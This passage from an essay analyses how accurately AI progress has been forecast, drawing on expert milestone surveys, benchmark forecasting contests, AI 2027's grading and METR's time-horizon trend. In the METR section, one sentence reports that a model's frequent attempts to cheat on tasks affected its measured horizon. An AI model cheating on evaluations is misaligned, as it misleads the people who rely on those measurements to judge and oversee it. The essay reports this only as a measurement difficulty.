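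A study should report more than one specification, as a recent example shows. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs keep falling exponentially with time, but $12 to $15 under Wright's law and plausible scenarios for slower growth in production. The two methods have agreed in the past because production grew exponentially, so we can't yet tell from the historical record which one to trust.

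They also write that, in hindsight, the fall in solar and wind costs clearly could have been predicted much earlier. This claim has better support than most of its kind, since a few people did publish extrapolations of these costs and researchers have tested the method on many other technologies. But in the same paper they warn that many earlier forecasts overfitted the data and turned out wrong, so a fair assessment would have to count those too.

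### Writing down expectations first

One modern way to keep results from seeming obvious in hindsight is to ask people what they expect before the results exist. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* introduces this remedy with a 1949 review by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld of a large study of American soldiers. Lazarsfeld listed the reverse of several findings, claiming for example that men from the countryside had been in better spirits than men from cities. He gave each an explanation that made it seem obvious, then revealed that the researchers had found the opposite.

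DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, proposed that social scientists systematically post descriptions of planned studies so that other people could predict the results. Readers could then compare the findings with what experts had expected, and a null result would be more interesting if most experts had expected an effect. Keeping the predictions over several years would show who forecasts well. A survey on the website the three researchers built takes 5 to 15 minutes, according to Counts (2019), in *Were those experiment results really so predictable?*.

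*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted on the site from 2020 to 2024, which received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Because the analysis starts with every posted project, readers can see that 34 results are missing, which they could not see in a collection of finished studies.

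The range of answers a survey offers needs care because it can shift people's predictions. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) describes a pilot with 106 people in which doubling the range of the response slider raised the average prediction from 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations. A question about AI that offers years up to 2100 might similarly draw later answers than one that stops at 2050. The pilot also suggested that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough for a precise average in similar projects, so the method need not be expensive.

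A researcher can collect predictions in advance for milestones that no system has crossed and for the results of her own retrospective study, though it is too late to do so for AlphaGo. Before anyone codes the data, she could ask AI researchers what share of the forecasts on her list fell within two years of the actual date. If they say 60% and the answer is 20%, they can't easily claim afterwards that they knew it all along.

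### What careful design cannot repair

Some trends left no record. If a group tried to build a program for some task in 1985, made no progress and published nothing, no sampling rule will bring that attempt into the sample. Worst-case bounds don't help either, because they require a count of the missing cases. The researcher can only restrict her conclusion to goals that somebody wrote down.

A long list can also contain little independent evidence. In Costa's audit, 52 of 71 measurements came from METR's time-horizon work. The squares of each source's share add up to 0.542, and 1 divided by 0.542 is 1.85, so the record is about as varied as one drawn equally from two sources, though it has sixteen. Hindcasts of one milestone from 2000, 2005 and 2010 also overlap, so they aren't independent either. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by simulating thousands of artificial datasets with the same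 overlaps and checking how much the results varied by chance.

The hardest problem is that different milestones may have a common cause. Cheaper computing helped programs play chess, recognise pictures and play Go, so forecasts that misjudged computing would have gone wrong on all three together. If the errors of n milestones all have the same variance and any two have correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as one from

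n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent milestones. With 100 milestones and a correlation of 0.2, that is 4.8. With a million it is still just under five. The likelihood given earlier multiplies the cases as if they were independent, so it would make the results look far more certain than they are.

The researcher can leave out all the games, then all the vision tests, and see whether the answer changes. This shows whether one field dominates the result, but it doesn't remove the effect of a cause common to every field, such as the falling cost of computing. To isolate that effect, she would need periods in which computing became cheaper at very different rates, and AI's history may contain too few of them. If most of her milestones come from decades when costs fell rapidly, even an otherwise sound study could reveal little about how accurate the same forecasts would be if costs fell more slowly.

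## What forecasts fixed before the outcome show

Forecasts published before the event as part of a fixed list are the least exposed to selection and hindsight bias. Several such lists now exist for AI milestones. Scoring them still takes judgment, because someone has to decide whether AI has reached each milestone and what cutoff date to use.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked leading AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and 352 replied. The median answer for each milestone is the year by which they thought machines had an even chance of reaching it. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander compared these years with what had happened by 2023. He counted six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six that came later, and called the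 experts' accuracy "mind-boggling".

By then AI systems had reached eleven of the 32 milestones. Alexander counted an unreached milestone as late if its median forecast year had passed, and otherwise left it out. The dates in his table give at least seven late milestones, not six, but his rule for unreached milestones matters more. He counted a milestone forecast for 2026 only if AI reached it early, which is the truncation problem again. His results look different when sorted by forecast date.

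| Median forecast | Milestones | Crossed early | Crossed on time | Crossed late | Not crossed by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or before | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024–2026 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| After 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

About half of the nine milestones due by the end of 2022 should have arrived by their median year, but only one did, winning at poker. Three more arrived within a year after theirs. The experts had therefore expected these nine milestones too soon. All six early crossings come from the group forecast for 2024–2026, where any milestone reached by 2023 was necessarily early. The even split of six and six combines these two groups.

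There seems to be no later scoring of the whole list. One would be useful because 28 of the 32 median dates fall in 2026 or earlier, so nearly every milestone could be scored on equal terms at the end of this year. It would also include at least one error of about forty years. The experts expected AI to prove theorems as hard as those in top mathematics journals by 2066, but AI systems proved dozens of new theorems in 2026, as Cotra mentions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

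*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of crossings implied by the 2016 forecasts with the number that occurred, which avoided truncation much as Dillon had with the Metaculus questions. The forecasts implied 3.92 crossings by 1 January 2022 (95% confidence interval 1 to 7), and two occurred. The shortfall is a slight sign that the respondents were optimistic, but it is well within what chance could produce.

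The scorers disagree, however, about which milestones AI had crossed. Zhang and colleagues counted two: poker and a set of Atari games, which DeepMind's program Agent57 mastered in March 2020. Alexander dates four crossings to before 2022. Only poker is on both lists, and he still marked Atari as uncrossed in 2023. If the expected 3.92 crossings refer to the same 32 milestones, the experts look almost perfectly calibrated by Alexander's count, but Zhang and colleagues' count is only about half of what they expected.

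The forecast dates also depend on how the survey answers are combined. For poker, Alexander gives the experts' median as 2019, the year a program won. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, combined the curves, and got mid-2021. The same survey was therefore either right about the year or about two years late. For Atari, the two dates are 2026 and late 2033.

### Asking the same questions again

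In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked a new group of researchers to forecast 18 of the same milestones. For 13 of the 18 milestones, the new forecasts were earlier than those from 2016. The date for a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for doing well in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for students, moved 29 years closer. Respondents in 2016 estimated when a milestone would be feasible for a well-funded laboratory, whereas those in 2019 estimated when somebody would achieve it and make it public. That difference should have made the 2019 dates later, so the change of opinion was probably larger than it looks.

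Either group's forecast for the novel could still turn out to be wrong. But researchers had moved their dates earlier even though slightly fewer milestones than expected had been crossed, which suggests that they were responding to something other than the number crossed. Zhang and colleagues mention new language models as a possible reason. Even the revised dates could be far off. The 2019 group thought the Atari milestone would take until 2024, but the announcement by Agent57's developers that they had reached it came only about five months after that forecast.

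Grace repeated her survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. Alexander scored it about a year later and found nine milestones that had come earlier than forecast and none that had come later. No milestone could have been late by 2023, however good or bad the forecasts were, because the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024.

The nine milestones still count against the experts, who had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. Three had already been reached when the survey went out. Respondents expected a program to win at poker by 2027, eight years after one had done so. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey, reached another five, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. Because one system reached all five, they are closer to a single large surprise than to five independent errors.

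The forecast dates suggest that many respondents had little to go on. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years ahead, and in 2022, 22 of the 32 were exactly five or ten years ahead. Alexander suspects that people name a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard or an easy task, whatever the year. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years ahead. The order in which the 2022 experts expected AI to master the tasks also correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. People who answer like this will look accurate whenever the milestones happen to take about as long as they usually say.

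### Benchmark scores a year ahead

Forecasts for the following year have mostly done better, though the first large attempt went badly. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the record scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters worked through a website called Hypermind. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. For June 2022 they predicted a record of 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the exam covering many subjects, they predicted 57% and the result was about 68%. Both results lay far out in the tails of their predictions, while the two benchmarks for vision came out closer.

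Almost all of the error on MATH came from Google's Minerva language model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50% at around the time of the deadline. If Google had published it a month or two later, the same forecast would have been about six points too high. The forecasting website may also have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. One of them wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* that the website limited how widely they could spread their predictions. He thought this limit might have made his MMLU forecast fail, but that his MATH forecast would very likely have failed anyway.

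After seeing these results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his prediction and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his MATH forecast was slightly high and his MMLU forecast slightly low. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information but again gave almost no chance to the actual MMLU score.

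Because Steinhardt wrote down his reasons, he could also check whether he had been right by luck, as Hsu perhaps was about Go. He expected several kinds of improvement to raise MATH scores by about 14 points, and they rose by 18. Most of the improvements he listed happened, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data, and some of the gain came from a training step he hadn't considered. Reasons that mostly held up are much better evidence of understanding than an accurate number alone, although these cover two questions and come from one forecaster.

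The largest recent test is a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column of the table converts each difference into a forecast error in months, assuming that scores rose evenly during the year from their level just after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

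| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Approximate forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −1 month |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% | +9 months |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | −5 months |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | −3 months |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | Under a month |

These errors are small and go in both directions. The forecasters could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges did, so they were well calibrated. They did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the ranges contained it. Even so, if revenue grew at a steady rate from its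 actual level at the end of 2024, it passed $16 billion about five months earlier than forecast, an error no larger than the one on Cybench.

The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecasts depends on when people answered. While the survey was open, o3 was announced to have scored about 24% on the benchmark, where the previous record was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The forecast of 40% combines both groups. People who answered after the announcement had already seen the largest jump, which made the next twelve months much easier to forecast.

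Other forecasts over similar periods erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in 2025, described month by month how AI might reach superhuman ability. Two of them graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, something the scenario placed a year ahead would take about eighteen months. They also report that averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, so the result again depends partly on the scoring method.

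Most other people expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on general forecasting questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts came closer, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which he included, were also too low. But he chose which forecasts to score after the outcomes were known, in October 2026, so his comparison shares some of the weakness of the collections of old predictions about chess and Go.

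A tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a firmer comparison because its questions were fixed at the start. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity, including some questions that would resolve within a few years. The institute's own scoring, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's results.

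This suggests that the experts were ahead on AI, because both groups answered the same questions. It is harder to judge how inaccurate the superforecasters were in absolute terms. If ten events each have a 10% chance and one of them happens, a perfect forecaster will have given 10% to the event that happened. Even good forecasters will therefore have a low average probability for unlikely events that occurred, so judging their accuracy also requires their forecasts for the events that didn't occur.

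### METR's trend, carried forward

A trend line published in advance is also a forecast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon was then about 50 minutes and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper added that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

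Twenty months later, in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The seven-month trend implies only

50 minutes × 2^(20/7) ≈ 6 hours,

or about seven hours if one starts from a round hour. The same line would not have reached 27 hours until about the beginning of 2028. Taken at face value, the crossing came more than a year early.

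The faster trend would have done much better. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* describes a possible speed-up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, though it rested on six data points.

| Doubling time chosen in March 2025 | Horizon expected in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 hours |
| 5 months | 13 hours |
| 4 months | 27 hours |
| 3 months | 85 hours |

Someone who now wants to show that AI progress was predictable can pick a doubling time of four months, the middle of that range, and match the reported figure exactly. But the main result in 2025 was seven months, and few people could have justified relying on six data points instead of the whole series. The main forecast was too slow, and the range its makers considered possible was wide enough to include both the outcome and horizons three times as long. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon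 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* gave the original plot's doubling time as four months. That figure may describe a later version of the plot, but a reader who relied on it would think the forecast had been nearly perfect.

The larger difficulty is that the 50-minute and 27-hour horizons were measured on different tasks. METR had to change the tasks because too few remained that models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the set contained 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. The model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With the old tasks, METR could hardly have distinguished a 27-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

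New tasks can make a model's horizon look shorter if they are messier than the old ones, because the model will fail more of them, or longer if their estimated human times are too long. These effects can be large. METR's first revision, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. How METR counts failures also affects the horizon. In June 2026, it found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's frequent attempts to cheat.

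A test over a shorter period avoids the change of tasks. METR also measured Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, on the original set and got a horizon of 289 minutes. Eight months of growth at the seven-month pace would have given about 110 minutes. The trend would not have reached 289 minutes until about September 2026, so the forecast error is roughly minus ten months. METR's interval for the model runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which puts the original trend at its lower edge. The trend was therefore probably too slow even before the tasks changed, and the new tasks can't fully explain the later gap.

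Errors in timing the human workers seem unlikely to explain it either. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for such errors. A systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, because an error that affects all the horizons alike cancels out when one compares them. The analyst could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the trend.

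*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while beyond that difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The straight line of March 2025 was fitted partly to tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range, so anyone who knew this would have had a reason to expect slower doubling afterwards, but doubling became faster.

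Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows that how accurate a forecast looks can depend heavily on when it is scored. On 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. In early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that this now looked much too low and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours. If 27 hours on the new tasks is comparable, her January forecast was close and her March guess was far too high. Both assessments could still change, because the year isn't quite over and she had doubted that METR could write tasks long enough to measure the true figure.

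An accurate forecast of time horizons could still mislead someone about practical work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. METR's trend may still predict METR's own measure well, but a company that wanted to know when AI could take over a week-long project needed a forecast of how AI would perform on that company's work.

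### What gets onto a list

A list drawn up in advance can still be unrepresentative. Benchmark writers want tests that are too hard for current systems but still within reach, since a test on which every model scores zero for decades is of no use to them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release, and that each covers only a limited range of difficulty.

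When benchmarks all saturate in a similar amount of time, it is easy to look like a good forecaster. If every benchmark takes between one and three years, someone who answers "two years" each time will never be wrong by more than a year, even if they know nothing about the benchmarks. To show skill, they would have to predict which benchmarks will saturate first, and the 2022 experts could barely do that for Grace's milestones.

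Lists also favour tasks with clear answers, because somebody has to score them. When Zhang and colleagues added four milestones to their survey, they looked for ones with clear criteria that respondents would easily understand. AI may improve fastest on such tasks, because developers can train models by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. This is harder where success is vague. METR's update of November 2026 included some vaguer tasks. Its staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, according to Newsroom America. A list made only of checkable tasks would miss this, and would make progress look faster and more regular than it is across everything people want AI to do.

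Early scores cover only the questions that resolve first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that by mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. If those questions all had fixed dates, this need not bias the results, though it limits them to short horizons. Bias is a greater risk when an event prompts the scoring. Cotra graded ten of her forecasts for 2026 five months early because news about mathematics had convinced her that one of them had failed. Some questions become impossible to score. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people, but OpenAI removed that category in April.

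The forecasters select themselves too. About a fifth of the researchers Grace approached in 2016 replied. AI Digest found its 421 forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, which is not a typical view. Fewer people answered the later questions (317 for revenue, compared with 380 for the first benchmark), and only about a third of those gave a usable range. In Steinhardt's second year, one participant in two of the contests skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public, which removed an accurate forecast. Steinhardt thought that experts who register forecasts may be right more often than those who don't.

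### How the lists compare with chess and Go

For forecasts about a year ahead, these lists show more forecastability than the famous cases do. The errors in the 2025 survey ranged from five months early to nine months late, while Bostrom and Coulom, writing about Go two years before AlphaGo's match, were off by eight years. Part of the difference is that people predicting next year's score on a benchmark that models are already improving on have recent data on the same scale, which nobody had for a large company's first serious attempt at Go. In a similar case, Minerva on MATH, the one-year forecasts also failed badly.

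From about three to ten years ahead, the advantage disappears. The experts Grace surveyed in 2016 predicted six milestones four or five years too late, and five others had still not arrived one to three years after their median forecast dates. These errors are about as large as those for Go, but some forecasts were too late and others too early. The milestones due by 2022 suggest that AI tends to arrive later than experts expect, the opposite of what someone would conclude from AlphaGo alone. The surprises since then, above all ChatGPT and the mathematics of 2026, again suggest that it arrives earlier. But they came during one period of very rapid investment, so they may reflect one misjudgment about how fast that investment would grow more than many separate misjudgments about AI.

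There is almost no evidence on forecasts with horizons of twenty years or more. The oldest large list of milestones with dates is from 2016, so its forecasts for the 2040s and later can so far be proved wrong only if a milestone is reached early. This has happened with the theorems forecast for 2066. The same experts expected the bestselling novel in 2046 or 2059, depending on how their answers are combined, so that forecast can't be fully checked for another two or three decades.
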